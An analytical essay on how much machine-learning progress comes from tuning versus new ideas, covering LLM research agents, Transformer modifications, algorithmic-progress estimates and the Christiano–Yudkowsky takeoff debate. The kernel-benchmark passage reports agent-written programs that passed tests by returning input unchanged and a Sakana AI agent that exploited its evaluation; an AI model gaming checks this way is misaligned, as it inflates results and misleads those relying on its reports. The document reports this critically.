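Two of the classical tuners appear in the table below. TPE models which settings tend to score well and which score badly, then tries settings typical of the good group. CMA-ES samples settings from a normal distribution, which it moves and reshapes towards the better results. The new hybrid, Centaur, runs CMA-ES, but on 30% of trials it shows a language model the distribution's centre, width and shape and lets the model propose the settings. Scores are in bits per byte of text, so lower is better, and every method started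 from about 0.991. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

| Method | Can change | Best score, average |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
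| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All the code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |

When the search was limited to the 14 settings, the classical tuners clearly beat the language-model agent, which hardly moved from its starting point. Even random search did a little better than the agent, although 56% of its trials ran out of memory. TPE learned to avoid configurations that ran out of memory, and only 11% of its trials failed. The agent used Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, so a stronger model might do better within the same fixed space.

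Freedom to edit the code helped. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 does worse than TPE, but the gap is 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between seeds, so I would call it a tie. Centaur's lead with Opus 4.6 is larger, at 0.0029, or roughly two standard errors. With three seeds, that is promising but far from certain, especially since the best single run of plain CMA-ES reached 0.9741. The comparison also leaves out the cost of running the language models.

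TPE lowered the score by 1.4% by changing 14 numbers. The best agent, which could rewrite the whole program, lowered it by the same amount. The agent may have done more than tune settings, but anything else it did brought no measurable advantage in 24 hours.

### Whether agents do more than tune

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues that agents do search for new designs. (This is a different Li from Talwalkar's co-author.) Two agents, using Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Li found that the choice of architecture, rather than other settings, explained 94% of the variation in scores.

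That percentage measures how much the designs in the pool differed, not how the agents found the good ones. Li had fixed the options in advance: six pretrained networks for reading the images, five ways to combine the frames and four ways to summarise them. Choosing among these 120 combinations is much like choosing a setting. One of the six networks never scored above 0.556, while the best reached 0.9245, and in a pool with such unequal options, architecture will always account for most of the variation.

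A better test is the comparison with random search, for which Li trained 172 random designs. After 50 experiments the agents had reached 0.985 and random search 0.965; after 100 the gap was half as large. (These scores are higher than the 0.9245 that Li reports as the best result in the same paper, and Li does not explain the difference.) The agents' experiments are counted from the last of four bug fixes, when the agents had apparently seen the results of about 7,000 earlier experiments, whereas random search started with no earlier results. The best random designs all used the same pretrained network that the agents favoured.

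Li finds that much of the progress over the whole campaign came from repairing the bugs, and that improvement afterwards was slow. Li also built the software that ran the agents. The validation set had only about 150 videos, so some of the thousands of candidates could have scored well by luck.

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more directly what agents change. They tested 29 combinations of model and reasoning effort on ten research programs, giving the agent four hours to improve the training algorithm. They then trained a new model from scratch with the agent's code and compared it with a model trained with the original code on the same hardware for the same time. On their scale, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

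Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 changed only things like training length, settings or model size, and not how the model learns. They averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed the objective, the update rule or the data, and averaged 0.226. Agents can therefore do more than tune, and they tried to do so more often when they reasoned more. The higher average may partly reflect this extra reasoning rather than the kind of change. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the result was worse than the agent's starting code.

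### How the starting point sets the headline

A speedup is a ratio, so a slow enough starting program can make any search look impressive. In *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026), an agent searched for a faster kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. The best kernel it found was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the competent version from which the search started, because that version was already 5.2 times as fast as the draft.

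The same paper reports several results that shrink in this way. On a standard set of 100 kernel tasks, the agent produced a correct program for 51%, and the median speedup over ordinary PyTorch was 1.0001. Two programs appeared to be 61,000 times as fast as PyTorch, but they returned their input unchanged. They passed because the task was to replace negative numbers with zero and the test data contained no negative numbers. Chen also cites an agent from Sakana AI whose claimed speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 after others removed the cases where it exploited the evaluation.

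Default settings can also leave room for improvement. Tuning software that serves language models to users improved performance by 26 to 28% for SGLang and 1% for vLLM. These gains may not carry over to other machines. One configuration was 17% faster on one machine but only 0.5% faster on another machine of the same hardware model.

Anthropic reports a far larger figure for its own models. In its test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with an earlier Claude to about 52 times with a recent one, a figure that Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* repeats. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes Anthropic's internal research evaluation as optimising a model on a CPU node, which has ordinary processors and no graphics cards.

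If the starting program stayed the same, its quality doesn't affect the comparison between the two models, and the newer Claude's code runs about 17 times as fast as the older one's. That is strong evidence of better programming, but it doesn't show much about how much faster Anthropic could train its real models, because engineers have already spent years removing waste from the programs that train them. An unoptimised program can contain several unrelated inefficiencies, and six fixes that each double its speed would make it 64 times as fast. We would need to know how fast the same program runs after a competent engineer has optimised it to judge the 52-fold speedup.

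A contest's speedup also depends on how slow its starting program was. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a similar contest to train a model that reads tables of data, in which the record time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92. This 81-fold speedup is more than twice that of the NanoGPT contest, but the difference may be due to a slower starting program rather than more inventive contestants.

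### What was left in a well-tuned recipe

The NanoGPT contest avoids this problem if one counts only the gains since May 2025, when training was already 15 times as fast as at the start. By June 2026, contestants had cut the training time from 179 seconds to 77. They made a recipe that dozens of people had already tuned in public another 2.3 times as fast, a larger speedup than any optimiser achieved over AdamW in the equal-tuning tests.

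No single documented change came close to providing that factor. It accumulated over more than 50 records, most of which saved a second or two. The agents' gains on other tuned recipes were also small, at 0.6% per accepted change in autoresearch and 2% from 10,000 runs on the optimiser track. Run-to-run noise would not have hidden a large gain, so within the contest's rules, large single improvements to a tuned recipe must be rare or hard to think of.

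However, the rules limit which improvements the contest can find. They fix the text and the target loss, and because a model reaches this target in about a minute, the contest cannot identify methods that help only with far more computation. In January 2025 one contestant redesigned the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and finished in 2.77 minutes when the record was 2.99. The entry cut the time by 7%, about five times the saving of a typical later record, but it did not count because contestants must keep the tokens fixed.

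The contest also favours changes that help immediately. Each new idea has to beat a recipe whose settings were tuned for its existing components, so a very different design might need weeks of retuning before it could compete. Few people would spend that long without setting a record, and the agents on the optimiser track gave up on SOAP much sooner.

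## Which language-model improvements survived testing

The speedrun and the optimiser tests both start from a Transformer. Google researchers published the design in 2017, and it soon replaced the LSTM in language models, so at least one large improvement in architecture held up.

An LSTM has to fit everything it keeps from the earlier text into a state of fixed size. A Transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token, and each layer combines these lists through a step called attention. For token *i*, the layer computes a query $q_i$, and for each token *j* up to that point, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It then averages the values with the weights

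$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l)}$$

This formula, which leaves out a scaling constant, is the softmax. The weights add up to 1, and the tokens whose keys best match the query get the largest weights. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

### Modifications of the Transformer

By 2021 researchers had published dozens of modifications to the Transformer, but the main language models used few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues re-implemented many of them in one code base at Google for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Their baseline had 223 million parameters and trained on about 34 billion tokens of web text. Most variants matched the baseline in either parameter count or computation, and nearly all used its hyperparameters.

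To measure noise, the study repeated the first eighth of the baseline's training five times. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.005 across those runs, so the difference between two single runs should have a standard deviation of about 0.007. Of the 51 variants in the results, 15 finished with a lower loss than the baseline, but only ten beat it by more than twice that standard deviation.

| Change | Final loss | Parameters, millions | Training steps per second |
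|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.838 | 223 | 3.50 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 1,100 | 3.18 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.785 | 648 | 3.20 |
| Five gated activation functions | 1.789 to 1.814 | 223 | 3.53 to 3.59 |
| Product key memory | 1.798 | 421 | 0.25 |
| RMS normalisation | 1.821 | 223 | 3.68 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.821 | 232 | 2.24 |

A gated activation function multiplies two transformations of a token's numbers, so that one controls how much of the other passes through, much like an LSTM's gates. SwiGLU was the best of the five. RMS normalisation is a simpler way of rescaling the numbers inside each layer. The other changes in the table made the model larger or slower. The mixture of softmaxes, for example, cut training speed by 36%. This is the output layer that gave a hand-designed LSTM its lead on the Penn Treebank.

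Narang and colleagues noticed that the helpful changes were mostly minor, or made the model bigger or slower, or came from the code base they were using. They suspect that many improvements depend on details of the code they were developed in. The people who worked on that code may also simply have had good ideas. For example, Shazeer, a co-author of the study, had proposed SwiGLU, which many other groups have since adopted in their own code.

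Errors in the reimplemented code are unlikely to explain the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied found it correct.

The fixed hyperparameters are a more serious problem. They favour the baseline and small changes to it, because a small change can usually keep the old settings. Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations for one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. With one of them, its loss after an eighth of the training fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. That gain was about two and a half times as large as SwiGLU's at the same stage, though some of it came from a slightly larger model. Narang and colleagues reply that a useful change should not need delicate settings, and that the old settings should have suited at least a few of the other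 variants by luck. This is a fair standard for a developer who wants an easy gain, but it doesn't show that the large changes would have failed with settings chosen for them.

### Newer changes at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent equivalent to the earlier study, and it also gives every design the same settings. It tested 19 changes, nearly all of them newer than the earlier study's. (The paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline.) The baseline already had SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, which are standard in open models such as Llama and Qwen. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters, was trained on 23 billion tokens and was evaluated on 12 standard tests.

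The baseline averaged 48.3% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above it, six more than two below, and seven in between. With 19 comparisons, luck can produce a few such differences. After a correction for this, only two improvements remained. Softpick, which sets every attention weight below the average to zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its numbers, gained 0.7. Zhao and colleagues then trained larger models with 3 billion parameters. Training with HybridNorm broke down on all three seeds, while Softpick stayed ahead of the baseline.

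Even Softpick's gain is less certain than this suggests, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. A t-test that allows for this gives *p* = 0.0053, and multiplying by 19, the number of comparisons, gives 0.10. However, all seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline at that size, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. All seven were compared with the same baseline run, which may have been unlucky, but if the noise is similar at both sizes, bad luck would not explain the whole lead. Several of these changes probably help a little.

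The shared learning rate of 0.0003 is another weakness. It is less than a tenth of the best rates that Wen and colleagues found for models of 520 million parameters, so the ranking might change at a better rate.

A change that raises the loss only slightly can also lower test scores a lot. Sigmoid attention computes each attention weight separately, so the weights need not add up to 1. It raised the loss by 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points.

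Two of the worst failures, HyperConnections and AttnRes, change how layers pass information to one another. Their inventors had reported gains in far larger models, so these failures do not rule out a benefit at larger scale. Zhao and colleagues also left out part of the original HyperConnections.

### Gains from single changes and from all of them together

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, since revised) studies how gains depend on scale. It treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function *f* of training computation, so that a new method needs only $C/f(C)$ to match an old one trained with computation *C*. For a scale-dependent improvement, *f* might rise from 8 to 29 as *C* grows, so no single number describes the gain.

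They first undid individual changes in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trying at least three learning rates each time, and measured how much computation it took to reach a loss of 5.3. SwiGLU reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.17 compared with an older activation function. Rotary embeddings reduced it by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original way of encoding word positions. The factor was 1.87 for normalising before each part of a layer instead of after it, and 1.67 for using AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

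Together, the tested changes made the modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at that loss, whereas multiplying their individual gains gives 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they built an older-style Transformer without four of the later changes. The modern Transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as the older-style one, whereas multiplying the individual gains would give 3.55. A likely reason is that the parts of a modern Transformer work well together, so removing one also makes the others less effective.

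Part of the shortfall comes from how the gains were measured. The single gains come from individual training runs, but the combined ones come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When all the gains are measured from individual runs, the modern Transformer is 2.7 times as efficient as the older one and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Multiplying the gains would then predict about 7.8 instead of the measured 5.9, a much smaller error.

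### The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM

For the scaling experiment, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They based the LSTM on the recipe of Melis and colleagues, whose retuned LSTM had outperformed competing recurrent models. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design at 11 sizes.

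Because text is partly unpredictable, the loss cannot fall below a floor, estimated at 1.9. At the earlier loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above this floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern Transformer. At 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. The figure of 29 may be partly extrapolated, because on the fitted curve the LSTM needs nearly 10¹⁸ operations to reach that loss, while the largest LSTM, at 40 tokens per parameter, would have used about 10¹⁷.

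The curves are power laws. Above the floor, the older-style Transformer's loss is $74.9\,C^{-0.089}$ and the LSTM's is $39.7\,C^{-0.067}$. If the LSTM needs *g* times as much computation as a Transformer trained with *C*, then

$$39.7\,(gC)^{-0.067}=74.9\,C^{-0.089},\qquad\text{so}\qquad g\approx\frac{C^{0.328}}{13{,}000}.$$

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation therefore roughly doubles its lead. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the lead to 77 at 2017 budgets. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023, the formula gives a lead of about 1,400, or about 1,300 with their unrounded numbers.

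The four later changes to the Transformer hardly altered the exponent, which was 0.093 for the modern version and 0.089 for the older one. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from these changes as constant. If the small difference in exponents is real, the gain would double between 10¹⁵ operations and the amounts of computation used in 2023, but it would still be much smaller than the Transformer's lead over the LSTM.

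### A misjudged recipe

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Computation is roughly 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into parameters:

$$N\propto C^{0.73},\qquad D\propto C^{0.27}.$$

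Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced Kaplan's error to small test models, an incomplete parameter count, and a warm-up period of the same length for every model.

At 1.3 × 10²² operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula that Gundlach and colleagues use gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, and the simpler rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 10 billion and 210 billion. By the Chinchilla formula, following Kaplan's rule wastes almost no compute at 10¹⁹ operations, but it uses 1.8 times as much as necessary at 10²¹, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 times at 10²³.

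This is a tuning gain, since the developer changes only two settings. It resembles the LSTM's tuning gain, except that a careful test with small models would not have found it. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022, but Gundlach and colleagues concede that for many models nobody knows whether they did.

### The share of two changes in the total

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues credit the move from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule with a factor of 352, and the correction of that rule with 3.7. The remaining changes contribute about 2.6, most of it an assumed factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, taken from other papers. The total is 3,360. Because the factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

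$$\frac{\ln 352+\ln 3.7}{\ln 3{,}360}=\frac{5.86+1.31}{8.12}\approx 0.88.$$

The Transformer alone accounts for 72%.

These totals are for a Transformer with a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. If the LSTM has that budget instead, the older-style Transformer's lead falls from 1,300 to about 230, according to the fitted curves, because the Transformer that matches the LSTM is much smaller.

The choice of baseline also determines how fast progress appears to be. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer on ever larger budgets. Its efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x. Rising budgets can therefore produce a steady measured rate of algorithmic progress without any new algorithms.

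### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest models in the experiment had under 30 million parameters, and the 2023 estimate extends the curves over about five powers of ten. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The total also differs between versions of the paper. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the 2026 ICML website gives 6,930, about twice the current figure. The share of the scale-dependent changes is close to 90% in both versions and stayed above half throughout the sensitivity test, so it is much better supported than the total.

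The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had one layer, which is reasonable at these sizes because a two-layer version did worse throughout. But Melis and colleagues got their best result at 24 million parameters from four layers, and nobody would build a one-layer LSTM with billions of parameters. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM's learning rate but took most other settings from a recipe for much smaller datasets. They found that one of these settings, dropout, fit badly, since removing it lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The LSTM's training corrections also reached back only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could learn from all 128 in a sequence. However, 128 tokens is very short, and the Transformer might gain more than the LSTM from longer texts.

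Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain the progress estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 230 published language models and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months. They extrapolated a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, which is 6.5 times the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can account for.

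The gap means less than it seems to because the larger number is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a factor of about 7,400, while one of 14.3 months gives about 190. Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

Better training data may explain some of the rest. The total of 3,360 leaves out data selection and the splitting of text into tokens, for which Gundlach and colleagues cite factors of up to 3 and 1.68. Including both would raise the total to about 17,000, but each figure could be off by a factor of ten, so the close match with 22,000 is partly luck. In a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, a researcher who also worked on the study by Ho and colleagues argues that data quality probably caused much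 of the measured progress. The researcher points out that models kept improving in the past year without much growth in training computation, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot easily explain.

The two studies also disagree about the Transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate its gain at a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, or about a fifth of all algorithmic progress on a log scale. Their statistical model assumes that the Transformer lowers the reducible part of the loss by the same percentage at every size, so it could not detect an advantage that grows with size. The scaling experiment is better evidence on this point because it trained both designs on the same data.

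### What a small test in 2017 would have shown

A small comparison with equal tuning would have shown in 2017 that the Transformer was better. At a loss of 5.3, the older-style Transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of about 6 on the fitted curves and a little over 2 in individual runs. Even the smaller factor is more than any optimiser gained over a tuned AdamW. But nobody could have predicted the later factor of several hundred from a test at one size.

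A test at several sizes could have shown that the lead was growing. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia V100 processors, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The researchers would still have had to extrapolate the curve far beyond their data.

Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most valuable advances need large amounts of computation to develop and test. His group combined three smaller advances in a model of 165 million parameters and measured a gain of 3.5, much less than the 10 to 50 he cites for the Transformer at scale. A critical reply on its LessWrong page objects that the three largest advances he identifies all began at tiny scale, and that his experiments do not show whether gains depend on computation. The evidence on the Transformer favours the critic, since its lead was already visible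 in very small models. The Chinchilla correction supports Josephson, because it gave almost no gain at 10¹⁹ operations.

The choice of data would have mattered as much as the size of the computer. Gundlach and colleagues used 40 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the million words of the Penn Treebank are enough for a network of only about 25,000 parameters. If their fitted curves hold for networks that much smaller than the ones they trained, the LSTM would have beaten the transformer.

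## What the cases imply about undiscovered improvements

In many of the re-tests, an old method or a random draw did about as well as a far more elaborate method. There are at least four possible explanations, and they lead to different guesses about what researchers have yet to find. The competing designs may be nearly equal in quality. Experts may have built most of the gain into the search space before the search began. The evaluation may be too inaccurate to identify the better designs. Or a better design may show its advantage only with more computation than the test allowed. Several explanations can be true of the same experiment, but researchers can test for each separately.

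### Four explanations for a tie

If nearly all the designs in a space are equally good, no search of that space can gain much. A researcher can check this by fully training a random sample of designs, retraining some with other seeds, and subtracting the variance due to the seed from the total. Yang and colleagues' 214 random image networks had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and a single run had noise of about 0.12 points. The real differences between networks therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.23² − 0.12²), or about 0.2 points.

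How much improvement remains to be discovered depends on the shape of the distribution's upper end. If accuracy followed a bell curve, the best of the 10¹⁸ designs in that space would lie almost nine standard deviations above the average, or about 1.7 points. The average design misclassified 2.97% of the images, so the best one would avoid more than half of those errors. But the best of the 214 sampled networks scored only 2.3 standard deviations above the average, while a bell curve predicts about 2.75 for a sample of that size. This is weak evidence that the upper end is shorter than a bell curve's and that 1.7 points is too high, because 214 networks are too few to establish how good the best of 10¹⁸ designs would be.

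A space can also look easy to search because experts put the gains there in advance. Researchers can test for this by comparing an average design from the space with designs outside it, using the same training recipe. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the number of cells, which people choose by hand, mattered much more than the contents of a cell. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated one mathematical problem, the bound improved about twenty times as much as it had when AlphaEvolve searched the old formulation. In these cases, people found large improvements by changing the space. Other improvements may lie in directions nobody has tried, and a tie between search methods inside the space is no evidence of how many there are.

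If the evaluation is inaccurate, the search may already have rejected good designs. Random noise mostly hides small gains. Zeng and colleagues used 18 validation tasks for Terminal-Bench, on which each score has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. With that much noise, a version that is truly 3 points better would beat the old one in about 63% of single comparisons, while one that is 20 points better would win about 98% of the time. Re-testing a sample of rejected candidates on fresh tasks would give an estimate of how many good ones the search had missed.

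Large differences can also be hard to detect with some evaluations. The designs in NAS-Bench-101 differ widely in accuracy, yet when Yu and colleagues scored them using shared parameters, only about 60% of pairs were in the right order. Repeating a misleading evaluation does not correct it, so a researcher has to train some designs separately and check whether the shared-parameter scores rank them in the same order.

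An advantage that grows with computation is harder to notice, because a small test may miss it even when the result is accurate. Suppose a new method needs twice as much computation as the standard one to reach the same loss in a test at 10¹⁷ operations. Suppose also that its relative efficiency grows as fast as the Transformer's did against the LSTM, in proportion to $C^{0.328}$. Anyone who tested it only at 10¹⁷ operations would drop it, but it would match the standard method at about eight times that computation and be about 22 times as efficient at 10²² operations.

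Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms reduce performance at small scale but would improve it at large scale. Nobody knows how many such methods researchers have discarded. Researchers can find them by training the new method and the baseline at several model sizes, tuning each at every size, and comparing how quickly their losses fall as size increases. An advantage can also shrink as models grow. Wen and colleagues reported this for Muon, but Qiu and colleagues dispute it.

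### What a failed random search proves

Suppose a fraction *p* of the designs in a space would be large improvements, and *n* random draws find none of them. The chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If more than 3/*n* of all designs were large improvements, a random search of *n* designs would have more than a 95% chance of finding at least one. So if the search finds none, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in *n* designs are large improvements.

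With a thousand draws, the limit on the share of large improvements is 0.3%, so a space of a billion designs could contain up to about 3 million of them. Lowering the limit to 1,000 designs in a billion would take 3 million draws. Fully training a recurrent cell on the Penn Treebank takes half a day of processor time. At that rate, 3 million draws would take about 4,100 years.

The limit also assumes that the researcher recognises a large improvement after drawing it. If the evaluation detects only a fraction *r* of large improvements, the limit rises to 3/(*rn*). If *r* is one half, up to 6 million could remain in the same space. "Large" here refers to the gain under that experiment's training recipe, which may not suit every design.

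How much a failed search should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a space of designs contains no large improvements and a 50% chance that one design in a million is a large improvement. If a thousand random draws find none, the second probability falls by only about 0.025 percentage points, because the search would nearly always have found nothing in either case. Someone who expected one design in a hundred to be a large improvement should give up that belief after the same search.

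In NAS-Bench-101, random search missed designs that are known to be better. After 2,000 draws, it was on average about half a point short of what complete validation data would have found, and guided methods closed much of that gap. Guided search can find rare designs when similar designs perform similarly, because a decent design then helps it locate better ones. In such a space, a guided search that finds no improvement is stronger evidence that none remains than a random search that finds none in the same number of trials.

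The same arithmetic applies loosely to researchers' ideas. None of the 19 Transformer modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested at 1.2 billion parameters gained more than 0.9 points. If they were a random sample of ideas, the upper limit on the share that are large improvements would be about 15%, so as many as 150 of the next thousand could be. The true share is surely far lower, but the evidence for that comes from the field's whole history, not this test. Published ideas are also better than a random sample because they have already passed some selection, but the test's shared settings made some of them look worse.

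These limits apply only to designs inside the search space. Sampling a billion recurrent cells at random without finding an improvement would not change the probability that a design like the Transformer remained to be discovered, unless we believed that good cells and good designs of other kinds tend to occur together.

### Two readings of weak baselines

When a new method loses its lead after retuning, it is because the old method has improved, and that improvement was often available for years. The result therefore supports the view that researchers overlook large gains, as well as the view that new ideas rarely bring them.

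The LSTM's overlooked gain on the Penn Treebank was about three times the recurrent highway network's reported lead over it. The table compares some later gains by how many times they reduce the computation needed to reach the same loss. The optimiser figures come from the equal-tuning tests of AdamW, and those for the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction come from Gundlach and colleagues.

| Change | Kind of gain | Factor |
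|---|---|---|
| Best new optimisers over a tuned AdamW, around a billion parameters | New method | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| A better learning rate for AdamW | Overlooked setting | Up to 2 |
| Four later changes to the Transformer, combined | New components | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Chinchilla correction at 1.3 × 10²² operations | Overlooked setting | 3.7 |
| Transformer over LSTM, small models | New architecture | 2 to 6 |
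| Transformer over LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² operations | New architecture | About 1,300 (extrapolated) |

The overlooked settings improved results more than the new optimisers did, and at least as much as most new components. Only the new architecture improved results much more than the overlooked settings did, and mainly at large scale.

Researchers may also have written off methods that only lacked good settings. They long considered plain gradient descent much worse than Adam at training Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues cite 2025 work by Srećković and colleagues that found only a very small gap with the right hyperparameters. Gundlach and colleagues add that undiscovered "golden" settings could narrow some of the gaps they measured, including the LSTM's, since the field took years to find the best way to scale the Transformer and nobody has spent comparable effort on the LSTM.

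Unlike the other kind of gain, a tuning gain can be made only once. After someone has found good settings for a method, further tuning helps less. Each of the later records in the NanoGPT contest gained little, for example, although together they halved the training time. Overlooked gains should therefore be largest where few people have looked recently, such as in old baselines or at scales where experiments are expensive.

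The history contains too few large architectural gains to estimate how often they occur. Between 2012 and 2023, the Transformer was the only architectural change of its size in language modelling. If such changes arrive at random at a constant rate, one in eleven years gives a 95% confidence interval of about two to 400 years for the average wait between them. The rate was probably not constant, though, because the number of researchers grew enormously. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress consists of long periods of refinement interrupted by rare architectural transitions. Their decomposition fits this description but includes only one such transition.

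### Competition and the size of steps

If large improvements remain undiscovered, a developer who found one might pull ahead abruptly. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, debated whether to expect this, among other questions, in late 2021. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises their positions. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. (Doubling now takes about 25 years.) Yudkowsky expects a much more sudden takeoff.

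Christiano argues that valuable fields attract many researchers, who will soon try any simple change that would help a lot. If a trivial change could make a company's product ten times better, the company would already have made it. The improvements that remain at any time should therefore be either small or hard to find. He presents this as a tendency rather than a law, and still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

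Christiano also gave rough numbers for what he meant by "small". During the debate he said it was normal for the period for architecture research to halve training time. Yudkowsky brought up a new program that learned Atari games from perhaps a quarter as much play as its predecessors. Christiano replied that a fourfold gain in a year was unremarkable on a benchmark that few people were trying to beat. He said he would be seriously troubled if a clever insight in a field where few people were working led to a major application.

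The NanoGPT contest supports his view. Dozens of people could see the best recipe and try to improve it, and after the first months they found mostly small improvements. The Penn Treebank is a problem for his view, since many groups worked on that dataset without finding good settings for the LSTM. But a lower perplexity on old newspaper text was worth little money, and researchers had more to gain from a new design than from a better baseline.

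The Chinchilla correction is the more awkward case, because it concerned the most expensive models of the time. A model trained with 10²³ operations under Kaplan's rule used about 7 times as much compute as it needed, and researchers took two years to correct the rule. A factor of 7 is below the tenfold gain in Christiano's example, and equals about two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. It is uncertain whether many models followed Kaplan's rule. If they did, the oversight was larger than one would expect from competent companies spending heavily, but still too small for its correction to transform the field suddenly.

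Yudkowsky doubts that a crowd of researchers searches as thoroughly as the argument requires. He guessed, for example, that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide worked on machine translation. He thought most of them applied existing techniques to another language or made a small modification to beat the best published score. People can miss something valuable for a very long time under such conditions. The re-tests of recommenders, metric learning and optimisers support this complaint, because researchers in all three fields kept publishing small gains over baselines that nobody had tuned properly.

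His other main objection is that smooth progress on a technical measure can have abrupt consequences. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from an IQ of 5 to 15 produces a minor journal article, and going from 66 to 200 changes society, although the rate of progress is the same. Yudkowsky's own example is a nuclear reactor. If each neutron causes 0.999 further neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, and if it causes 1.001, the reaction grows without limit.

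The cases provide little evidence for or against this objection, because their results are losses, accuracies and computation, not effects on the world. The most relevant case is sigmoid attention, which raised the loss only slightly but lowered test scores sharply.

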